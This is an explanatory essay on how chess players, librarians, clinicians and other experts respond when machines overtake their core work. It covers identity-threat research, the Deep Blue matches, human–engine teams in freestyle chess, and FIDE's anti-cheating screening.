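# How Expert Communities Respond When Machines Overtake Their Core Work: Chess, Go, Mathematics and Other Professions

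## What counts as being overtaken, and how communities respond

Machines now do the central task of several expert communities better than any person can, or nearly so. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Radiologists, translators and protein scientists, whose work other people pay for as a service, have also encountered capable machines. In response, some people studied the machines, some organisations excluded them, and some people quit.

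Core work is the task that a community treats as proof of expertise. For chess players it is winning games, and for research mathematicians it is proving theorems. It may fill only a small part of the week, because a grandmaster also coaches and comments on broadcasts, and a mathematician also teaches and referees papers. Machines have overtaken a community when they do its core work better than its best members. This definition concerns only ability, so members may keep their jobs and their audience for decades after being overtaken.

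### Outperforming experts, becoming cheap, and replacing paid work

News reports that a machine has "beaten" a profession tend to conflate three events: a machine outperforms the best human, the machine becomes cheap and common, and people stop paying for human work. These events can be years apart, and one need not lead to another.

In chess, machines beat the champion and then became cheap, yet people still pay for human play. Deep Blue, which beat the champion, was a special-purpose supercomputer. By 2005 an ordinary engine (a program that plays or analyses a board game) would win any regular tournament on standard hardware, according to ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005). In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a handheld device, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a Buenos Aires tournament that included grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz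 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). The previous version of Pocket Fritz cost €49.99. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page from the maker of Pocket Fritz's engine, identifies the device as an HTC phone and gives its performance as 2938 Elo, above Kasparov's highest rating.

ChessBase sells chess programs, so both companies had reason to boast. The 2938 is also less reliable than it looks. A performance rating is an estimate based on the opponents' ratings and the score, and with a score this lopsided, one more draw in place of a win would have lowered it by roughly 100 points. Even so, a phone could beat grandmasters by 2009.

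Seventeen years after that, FIDE (2026), the International Chess Federation, published regulations for a world championship match in Geneva between Gukesh D and Javokhir Sindarov. The organiser provides a prize fund of 2.5 million US dollars, net of local taxes. Either player would lose to a free program running on a phone, and the regulations bar phones from the playing area. The prize fund is evidence that sponsors will pay for a human contest, but it covers only two players at the very top and doesn't show what coaches or the two-hundredth-best player earn.

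Experts can also lose paid work before any machine outperforms them. *The Growth of the Profession*, Estabrook's 1989 article on academic librarians, cites a study by Ruth Hafter that found libraries were giving lower-level staff tasks that had once belonged to professional cataloguers, having come to rely on computer networks for their catalogue records. The networks let many libraries share one expert's work, though they were no better than an expert at cataloguing a book.

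### Identity threat

A machine's success can hurt people whose income is safe. The usual term for this, identity threat, comes from organisational research. Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defined it as an experience that a person appraises as indicating "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, explains that value is the esteem that goes with an identity, meanings are what people understand it to stand for, and enactment is the activity through which they express it. A Go professional might find that the title commands less respect, stop believing that masters come closest to the truth of the game, or run out of tournaments to play in. Because the definition depends on a person's appraisal, only one of two colleagues watching the same match might feel diminished.

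Workers' accounts show the different harms. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) asked of AI-assisted work, "Can I stand behind it once it has made it?" This is a worry about meaning, since the participant still has the job and produces software. Clinicians in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) feared becoming "AI babysitters", which is closer to a loss of standing.

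Petriglieri also proposed a theory of how people respond when their identity is threatened. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* (Holmes, Whitman and colleagues, 2016) describes the theory's six responses. People can protect the identity as it is by criticising the source of the threat, hiding the identity, or arguing for its merits. They can also change the identity by giving it up, altering what it means, or caring about it less. The theory predicts that criticising and hiding leave the threat in place and that the other four responses remove it.

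The evidence for this scheme is mixed. Holmes and colleagues coded 84 written accounts of identity threats from business students and people who had attended a conference for working professionals. Only 28 fitted any of the six responses, and 25 of those were protective. The most common response was constructive action, which the theory had left out. It appeared in 24 accounts, and in 18 of them the threat was gone by the end. Criticising the source seemed to work in six cases out of seven, contrary to the theory's prediction. These numbers are small, and participants reported the outcomes themselves. The theory also assumes that the source of the threat has an opinion that can change. A chess engine has no opinion of grandmasters, so a player who argues for the merits of human chess must be addressing the public, sponsors or other players.

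People often mention identity threat, but how much it changes their behaviour is less clear. In a three-round survey, Yang found that employees who thought AI likely to replace their occupation also reported more withdrawal, such as reduced effort. Weaker professional identity, less meaningful work and greater job insecurity linked the two, and these links were weaker among people confident of mastering new technology. But *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a 2026 survey in Britain's National Health Service, found that identity threat added almost nothing to a prediction of who intended to use generative AI. Adding it to a model that already included usefulness, ease of use and social influence raised the share of variance explained from 78.3 to 78.7 per cent. This may understate the effect of identity threat, since people who feel threatened by a tool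 may also rate it as less useful. Still, the result suggests that not every refusal to use AI stems from identity threat.

### Professions and their claim to tasks

Identity threat is a theory about individuals. The standard work on what groups do is *The System of Professions* (1988) by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Abbott argued that each profession claims certain tasks as its "jurisdiction" and must defend that claim against other occupations. In the passage that Estabrook quotes, Abbott adds that no tie between a profession and its tasks "is absolute or permanent". A profession's success therefore depends on how its competitors are doing as well as its own efforts.

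Technical change can loosen the tie between a profession and its work. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book, gives the example of Google, which took over much of the searching that librarians used to do. Abbott thought a profession in this position could recover by claiming other tasks, because it can apply its abstract knowledge to new problems. The review cites schools of information that began to teach user experience design, a field computer scientists had neglected.

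The theory needs some adjustment to fit machines, because the rival claim to jurisdiction comes from the people who build the machine, or from an employer who would rather buy software than expertise, and not from the machine itself. One participant in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* speculated, for example, that hospital administrators might come to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI". Chess players are in an unusually strong position against such claims because their own federation decides who may enter its championship. The theory is also of limited use for forecasting because, as the 2019 review observes, it can indicate where professions will fight over tasks but not who will win.

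### Six adaptation strategies

The responses of communities and their members fall into six broad strategies:

- Learn from the machine: a chess player goes through lost games with an engine to find the mistakes.
- Work with it: a person chooses moves with an engine's help, a human–engine team that players call a centaur.
- Keep it out: FIDE sends players through a security check and can fine them up to 10,000 dollars for bringing in a phone.
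- Redefine the work: librarians stop presenting themselves as the people with the answer and become guides to sources.
- Set common rules: a journal requires every author to declare which parts of a proof came from an AI system.
- Leave: a medical student who expects software to read scans decides against radiology.

These strategies are ways of dealing with a machine, whereas Petriglieri's six responses are ways of dealing with an identity, and the two sets only partly overlap. People can also combine these strategies. For example, a player can train with an engine in the morning and submit to a search for hidden phones in the afternoon. Keeping a machine out means banning it from the core work, whereas setting common rules means allowing it there on stated terms.

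Communities also move from one strategy to another. *Defining What We Do-All Over Again* (Nelson and Irwin, 2014) traces how American librarians responded to internet search, using 199 articles published over 22 years in journals by and for librarians. In the early articles, librarians dismissed search engines as a niche technology and stressed their own superior value. They later came to see themselves as interpreters and connectors who point people towards helpful material, according to a news report on the study in the University of Oregon's *Researcher*. In Petriglieri's terms, they first protected their identity and then changed its meaning.

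### Kinds of evidence and how each can mislead

The librarian study is based on public statements, which are the easiest evidence to find and often the only evidence from the first weeks after a defeat. Their main weakness is that people who speak in public are rarely typical, and many have something to sell or defend. Articles by librarians for librarians show how they explained their profession to each other, but not whether library users noticed any difference.

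Surveys reach more ordinary members, but their results depend on who answers and what they are asked about. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) compared 164 medical students with 42 experienced physicians. The students saw a greater threat to physicians' expertise and status, averaging 3.05 on a five-point scale against the physicians' 2.38. However, the study recruited participants through social media groups and personal contacts, and asked them about "Sherlock", a fictional system whose description deliberately stressed its benefits and made it look powerful. Answers about a fictional system, collected from 2017 to 2019, are weak evidence of how doctors behave once a real one arrives. The gap between the groups may also have causes other than experience, since 72 per cent of the students were women, compared with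 40 per cent of the physicians.

A before–after comparison measures how behaviour differs before and after a dated event. In board games, the usual measure is move quality, which is how much a move lowers the player's estimated chance of winning compared with the engine's best move. If players' moves improve after a strong program appears, the program may be the reason, but so may other changes in the same years, such as better online training or a talented new generation.

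Staggered access offers a better test. Suppose that some players get an engine early and others late. Researchers can then subtract the late group's improvement from the early group's:

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (late group after − late group before)

If the early group's average loss per move falls from 3 percentage points to 2, while the late group's falls from 3 to 2.6, the engine's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.6 points, the difference between the two declines. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the engine. The estimate is wrong if the early group was keener to begin with, and too low if the late group picks up the engine's ideas by playing against the early one.

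Counts of jobs and new entrants don't depend on anyone's feelings, but they miss changes within the job. In the libraries Hafter studied, the number of librarians could have held steady while cataloguing passed to other staff. Rising demand can also hide the replacement of people for years, and the number of new entrants responds slowly wherever training is long.

Survivorship bias distorts several of these. Interviews with current members miss everyone who left and everyone who considered joining but chose something else. The software practitioners who spoke of lost craftsmanship were still in software. Those who had left might have given a worse account, or a better one if they had found work they preferred. Holmes and colleagues found only two people who had given up a threatened identity, but their survey began by asking participants to rank their five most important identities, a question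 poorly suited to finding people who had abandoned one.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose five professionals each lose 2 percentage points of winning chance per move and another five lose 4, for an average of 3. If the weaker five retire after a strong engine appears, the average drops to 2, and a before–after comparison will show a marked improvement although nobody has learned anything. Researchers can avoid this by starting from a list that predates the event, such as a federation's rating list or a graduating class, and finding out what happened to everyone on it.

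## Chess players' reactions to Deep Blue and the trial of human–engine teams

### Predictions before 1997

In 1968 David Levy bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. By 1978 he was an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, and he won the bet by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½ to 1½. That same year another International Master, the veteran Edward Lasker, took back his claim that computers could not play like a master because he had lost to the program. Levy held out until December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

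Some experts expected too much of the machines. Before twelve Dutch masters played twelve programs in 1989, the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik predicted a 6–6 tie, but the masters won 8½–3½. Kasparov had good reason to feel safe. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game, and in October 1989 he beat Deep Thought in both games of a match.

Each of these results measured only that year's machines, which kept improving, so trends were a better guide. At the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between strong players and programs, the programs took 16 per cent of the points in 1989 and 35 per cent in 1995. At an annual tournament in The Hague, which was also open to weaker players, the programs drew level in 1994 and led from 1995. The contest between grandmasters and machines came late and was short, but most people had fallen behind long before. In *Garry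 Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's later book, Collins reports Kasparov's estimate that by 1977 machines already played better than all but the top 5 per cent of humans.

### The Deep Blue matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, which was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. He then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. In the last game he kept the play slow and strategic, and Deep Blue moved its pieces into a corner where they had no useful moves.

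IBM doubled Deep Blue's processing power for the rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

The second game hurt Kasparov the most. Deep Blue could have won two pawns but instead made a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. He believed a machine would have taken the pawns, and he alleged that a grandmaster had intervened. He resigned the game, and the next morning his friends told him he could have forced a draw by giving check indefinitely. In the documentary *Game Over*, he called the game "a loss of the match, because I couldn't recover".

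IBM denied cheating and said its staff had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. It refused to give Kasparov the machine's logs, though it published them later, and it declined another match. Kasparov also complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM could study hundreds of his. That is a fair objection to the match as a test of strength, whether or not anyone cheated. The case for cheating was much weaker, since it rested largely on a move that looked too subtle for a machine. Kasparov's assumptions about machines also hurt him in the sixth game. He chose a dubious opening because he thought an engine would not sacrifice a knight without a concrete gain, but Deep Blue did.

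Kasparov was slow to change his mind. In the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?*, a writer who met him in 1999 recalls him shouting "Machine cannot beat me!" By 2010 he had accepted that computer superiority had been "just a matter of time", as he wrote in an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, though he still thought he would have had a good chance in a 1998 rematch. He also called Deep Blue a "$10 million alarm clock", and admitted that this had not made losing to it any easier. In a 2016 podcast he said that research for his book had raised his respect for IBM's team and lowered his opinion of the play on both sides. In a passage of the book quoted in strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, he calls his role "my blessing and my curse" and compares himself to John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

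In Petriglieri's terms, Kasparov first criticised the source of the threat and later changed what the defeat meant. But he was the one player with a personal grievance against IBM, so we can infer little from his case about the two-hundredth-best player. According to Kasparov, grandmasters had already begun to see the implications of machines that played a few kinds of position perfectly. Computer-chess specialists were delighted by the result, while AI researchers were pleased but also dismayed that Deep Blue had won by brute calculation instead of thinking like a human. Some people predicted that the public would lose interest in chess, and others that a computer would solve the game by finding a provably perfect way to play. Neither had happened when Kasparov wrote, thirteen years after the match.

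### From drawn matches to handicaps

The next big match seemed designed to meet Kasparov's complaints. Vladimir Kramnik, his successor as champion, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The programmers froze the code beforehand and gave Kramnik a copy to practise against for several months. If a game passed 56 moves, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his own copy. He won two games with what players call anti-computer tactics, playing conservatively for long-term advantages beyond the depth of the program's search. The match was drawn, as were Kasparov's two matches against machines in 2003, but by 2004 machines were winning by wide margins.

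| Match | Score (human–machine) | Explanation for the human's losses or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 2½–3½ | Human intervention, unequal access to games, tiredness |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4–4 | A severe blunder, then a risky sacrifice |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, January 2003 | 3–3 | Fear of a blunder, so he offered a draw in the last game |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, November 2003 | 2–2 | A single mistake |
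| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | ½–5½ | Too little preparation |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2–4 | An overlooked checkmate, then a gamble to save the match |

Explanations for losses shifted from the machine's conduct to the player's own lapses. After the X3D Fritz match, Kasparov felt he had outplayed the program overall. "I only made one mistake but unfortunately that one mistake lost the game," he said. He may well have been right, but avoiding mistakes is part of playing well, and programs were much better at it.

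It became harder to blame defeats on preparation after Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, scored only half a point in six games against Hydra, a special-purpose machine from Abu Dhabi. The *ICGA Journal* headed its report *Adams outclassed by HYDRA* (van den Herik, Nunn and Levy, 2005). In Bilbao, teams of three grandmasters lost to three programs by 8½–3½ in 2004 and by 8–4 in 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in the 2005 event is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

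Kramnik's 2006 match in Bonn is weaker evidence of a gap between humans and engines than its fame suggests. He drew four games, lost one from an even position by overlooking a mate in one, and lost the last while taking risks to level the score. But together with the Adams and Bilbao results, the match persuaded people that there was little left to learn from such contests. The computer scientist Monty Newborn said, "The science is done." After that, strong players mostly met engines at a handicap. In 2008 Vadim Milov, a grandmaster ranked 28th in the world, narrowly beat the engine Rybka when it gave up material at the start, and lost 1½–½ when it did not. By 2020 the handicap could be a whole knight, and the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with that advantage.

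### Advanced chess in León

In June 1998, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each with a PC beside the board. Kasparov called the format advanced chess. The player thinks of a plan and enters candidate moves, the engine searches for tactical refutations, and the player compares the results and chooses a move. Each man had an hour per game, so he could check only some of his ideas. For part of the match, they could also consult a database of past games.

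Kasparov and Topalov drew the match 3–3, a month after Kasparov had won 4–0 when they played rapid chess without computers. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, leaving the players to compete on strategy. That is plausible, but ten games across the two matches are too few to establish it. The match also did not test whether a human–engine team was stronger than an engine alone, because neither player faced an unassisted engine.

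### The amateurs who won in 2005

Freestyle chess offered such a comparison. In summer 2005, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was also developing Hydra, sponsored an online tournament in which entrants could use any help they liked, including engines, books, friends and grandmasters. An engine could also enter alone. The winner would receive $10,000.

An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7, then led the main event with 6½ out of 8. In the final it beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers, by 2½–1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, far below master level. Some observers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

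The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, running mainly the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged.

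Preparation also mattered. For the decisive game against Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. They had a strong pawn advance ready for move 16, which Stephen had found in a correspondence game, and by then they had more time on the clock than when they started. At move 23, they overrode the engines' top-ranked move to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. But they ran short of time in complicated positions, and they nearly lost a game in an earlier round.

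Kasparov generalized from their victory, writing that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The tournament supports Kasparov's claim about process less firmly than he implied. The other three semi-finalists were grandmasters, so strong humans with machines also did very well. The final was decided by a single win, with the other three games drawn. The amateurs were weak only at unaided chess. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that Stephen, asked for his credentials during the event, replied that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the server. Much of what Kasparov called process was expertise that chess ratings did not measure and that a newcomer could not have acquired by following a procedure.

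The defeat of the supercomputer Hydra is also ambiguous. Two versions entered. The 16-processor version played unaided and finished 24th. The 32-processor version finished 16th, but humans intervened in its play, making it a human–engine team, and its developers had installed it only two days before the start. The claim that teams beat the supercomputer therefore rests on eight games by one unaided entry, in the same year that Hydra beat Adams decisively.

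### Later freestyle tournaments

If a better process explained ZackS's success, ZackS should have kept doing well, at least until rivals copied the method. In June 2007 it finished 54th of 112 in the sixth tournament of the series, with 4 points out of 8. One event is a noisy measure, though, since Anson Williams finished 83rd in the same tournament and won the next one.

By then engines needed less help. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how an unaided copy of Rybka on 32 processors won that June event without losing a game. Arno Nickel is a correspondence chess grandmaster who reported on these tournaments and later directed some. About half the entrants let an engine play automatically, as did five of the ten finalists. No grandmaster qualified, which fits Kasparov's view that chess strength mattered less than people assumed. But engine-only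 players reached the final about as often as everyone else, so the results don't show that human process was adding much.

In the final, however, the 32-processor machine came sixth, and a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The ten finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare, whereas in the main event Nickel had played the machine without knowing whether his opponent was a person.

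Humans also needed time to add anything to the engines' play. At fast time controls in 2006, four unaided engines reached an eight-player final. The organisers slowed the next event to give people more time to analyse, and in 2007 they were planning even slower games.

### Teams against engines in 2014

The closest thing to a direct test is the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a round-robin with 30 invited entrants. In each round, entrants could play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against unaided engines, a score of 53½–42½.

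That is 55.7 per cent, but the centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. Giving both colours equal weight brings their score down to 54.4 per cent. The usual chess rating formula converts this into a difference in strength:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in Elo rating points. A score of 54.4 per cent corresponds to a small edge of about 31 points, which may be due to luck. If the games were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted score would run from about 49 to 60 per cent, a range that includes the 50 per cent expected with no advantage.

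The centaurs also had no edge over the best-equipped opponent, a private engine called Cryptic that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful computers. In 30 games against centaurs, Cryptic won four, lost four and drew 22. The centaurs' whole advantage came from their games against the other engines, of which they won 20 and lost nine.

Even if centaurs had a real advantage, it might not have come from human judgement. They typically had two PCs and several engines, and a program could compare engines and take the majority's choice without human help. Nine entrants usually played as centaurs but switched to an engine when they had other obligations, so some of the engine games were played by stand-ins. Nickel was also the tournament director and hoped the format would grow, though many of his figures are unflattering to humans.

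He listed what a person could still contribute: managing the clock, examining critical lines more deeply, comparing engines, and choosing between moves they rated equally. He also listed the costs, such as lost time, operating errors and misread output. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check available, but his engines rated the position as a draw and he trusted them. In later tests, Houdini 4 needed 80 minutes to give the move even a slight preference. A person could have helped by entering the next few obvious moves by hand, which let the engine Stockfish find the winning idea in about half a minute.

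Another way to compare teams with engines is to grade their moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4 to do this for games from the freestyle series. This gets around the shortage of decisive results, but Stockfish 4 is itself an engine. When a person correctly overrules the engines, it may make the same error they did and count the better move as a mistake.

### When the human stopped adding strength

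In a 2017 tournament on the server that had hosted the Freestyle Battle, an unaided engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a player put the draw rate at 89 per cent, excluding forfeits, disconnections and blunders that were mostly mouse slips. Three years earlier, about 67 per cent of Freestyle Battle games had been drawn. Another forum user thought that most of the remaining wins came from faulty opening preparation or from weak opponents, and some of the weakest were centaurs.

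So many draws make the human's contribution very hard to measure. At that rate, 100 games between teams and engines would produce only 11 wins. If the two sides were equally strong, the teams would still get at least seven of those wins by chance about a quarter of the time.

These results suggest that people clearly helped in 2005, helped in some conditions in 2007, and by 2014 added little or nothing against an engine on top hardware. The change can't be dated precisely, because none of the tournaments gave both sides the same engines, computers and time and added a person to only one side. The engines also changed from year to year, so an advantage over the engines of 2005 is not evidence of an advantage over those of 2017.

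Commentators also disagreed about how long teams would keep their advantage over machines. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that it would remain significant for much longer. Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could still outperform the top machines. A year later, according to *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern argued that the human in any useful human–machine combination would become a liability within ten years. The record of freestyle chess fits that timescale reasonably well, but it is a single case.

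Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Most games between leading players end in draws. This could mean that people add nothing, or that well-run engines make no mistakes for a better human to exploit, since a player can't win a drawn position unless the opponent errs. The remaining wins often come from opening preparation done before the game. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes preparing new opening moves well before play started, including a "human inspired" one at move 12 against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. In the 2014 figures, human–engine teams scored 20 of their 24 wins over engines with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening.

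## How chess reorganised training, fair-play rules and competition around engines

People used chess engines for practice long before the engines could do without human help. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. Early models played at amateur level at best, but owners could play them at any hour, and strong human opponents were scarce.

### Practising against chess computers

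Chess computers reached Western players much earlier than Soviet players. Soviet players had almost no access until 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo blocked imports of microchip devices. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to test whether the computers improved people's play. They followed the ratings of 19,285 tournament players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000.

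Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17. This is a small gain, enough to lift the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent. But the estimate covers every player in a region with access, including those who never used a chess computer. Only about one in six West German chess players surveyed in 1987 had one, so regular users may have gained a good deal more.

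Chess computers mainly helped players rated below the best computer on sale in a given year, so the strongest players had to wait for better machines. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise against. Between 1980 and 1988 the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7.1 points in Western Europe and 14.8 in the Soviet Union, which fits the idea that computers helped weaker players keep up.

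The Soviet Union differed from Western Europe in many other ways, especially around 1989, but two findings make rival explanations less plausible. First, the regions followed similar trends before 1977, diverged while only Western players had computers, and converged again after 1989. Second, the gain depended on whether that year's machines could beat the player, a pattern that a general economic or cultural change would not readily explain. The evidence from the moves themselves is weaker, because their quality improved only slightly overall, too little to rule out chance.

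Training with machines also made players slightly worse at exploiting serious mistakes. When an opponent made one, the chance of winning rose by 32 percentage points for players without access to a chess computer and by about 30 for players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute the difference to the computers' consistency, since people who train against them see fewer careless errors and so get less practice at punishing those errors. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance*, they recommend combining machine training with human partners. This is sensible, but their study did not test a combined programme.

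### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

Those results come from machines that most grandmasters could beat. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best players can learn from a program far stronger than they are. It used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

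They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a feature of its neural network that was more active along the preferred line. In simplified form, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

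Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's internal activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. The concept v is a list of weights on those activations. Keeping the total size of the weights small leaves most of them at zero.

Many concepts found this way are useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped any concept that they could reconstruct just as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's.

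The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
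|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but no comparison group tried the second set without studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

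The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least eight rises in ten changes would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this scattered imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The experiment did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. Go provides better evidence from real games played after a self-taught program appeared.

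### Searches and delayed broadcasts

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in conventional, human–engine and engine tournaments, and found that AI made their traditional competitive abilities obsolete. A federation that wants tournaments to measure those abilities therefore has to keep engines out of the games, even if players train with them.

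The ban on phones in the 2026 title match comes with close supervision. Under FIDE's regulations, the chief arbiter must be able to see the players' rest area, and players may leave the venue during a game only with permission and accompanied by an arbiter. At the 2025 World Cup, organisers used a detector that finds semiconductors even in switched-off devices, according to The Bridge, an Indian sports site. Amateur events have similar rules. The Serbian Chess Federation's *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) required spectators to pass a security check and banned them from carrying electronic devices.

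An accomplice among the spectators could follow the game, consult an engine and signal a move to the player. Some organisers therefore delay the broadcast, often by 15 minutes, so that outside advice arrives too late. A delay does not prevent cheating through an accomplice in the hall or a device hidden on the player.

Searches catch some people but cannot catch everyone. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* reports that FIDE took away Shevchenko's title and banned him for three years, one of them suspended, in a case involving a phone at the Spanish team championship. According to Firstpost, an official at a 2025 tournament in Paris said that its organisers could never guarantee complete detection, even with metal scanners and signal detectors.

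### Statistical screening and false accusations

FIDE also looks for cheating in the moves. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which the 2026 title match applies, approve only one statistical method, developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. It combines three tests: how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often the player chose a move of equal value, and how much worse the other moves were. It then compares the results with those expected from an honest player of the same rating:

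z = (observed result − expected result) / standard deviation

If the model predicts that a player will match the engine on 110 of 200 moves, with a standard deviation of 7, a player who matches it on 145 has a z-score of 5. A cheat who receives one hint in each of six games adds at most six matching moves, less than one standard deviation, although a single hint at the right moment can decide a game for a grandmaster. Screening is therefore much better at catching people who copy an engine throughout than people who consult it occasionally.

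FIDE presumes cheating above a z-score of 5.00 in over-the-board games and 4.25 online. An honest player would exceed the over-the-board threshold about once in 3.5 million cases and the online threshold once in almost 100,000. If FIDE brings disciplinary proceedings, the player must rebut the presumption. When there is other evidence, a score of 2.50 can support the case.

A score of 2.50 sounds damning, since an honest player reaches it only 0.62 per cent of the time. But suppose officials screen 100,000 tournament performances, 100 of them by cheats, and half the cheats score above 2.50. The screen then flags 50 cheats and about 620 honest players:

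share of flagged players who cheated = 50 / (50 + 0.0062 × 99,900) ≈ 7%

Accusing everyone on that list would be wrong more than nine times in ten. At a threshold of 5.00, officials would flag an honest player only about once in 35 such batches but would miss many more cheaters.

These calculations assume the model is well calibrated. If it underestimated the natural variation in honest play by a sixth, an honest player would cross the 5.00 threshold about once in 65,000 cases instead of once in 3.5 million. Outdated ratings cause a similar problem, because a child who has improved quickly plays much better than their rating predicts.

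### The Carlsen–Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day without giving a reason. The organisers tightened their searches and delayed the broadcast by 15 minutes. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board.

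Later that month Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after one move, then said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Carlsen cited Niemann's unusual rise and apparent lack of tension during their earlier game. In October the playing site Chess.com reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Chess.com had an interest in the dispute because it was buying Carlsen's company, but it also had far more data on Niemann's online games than anyone else.

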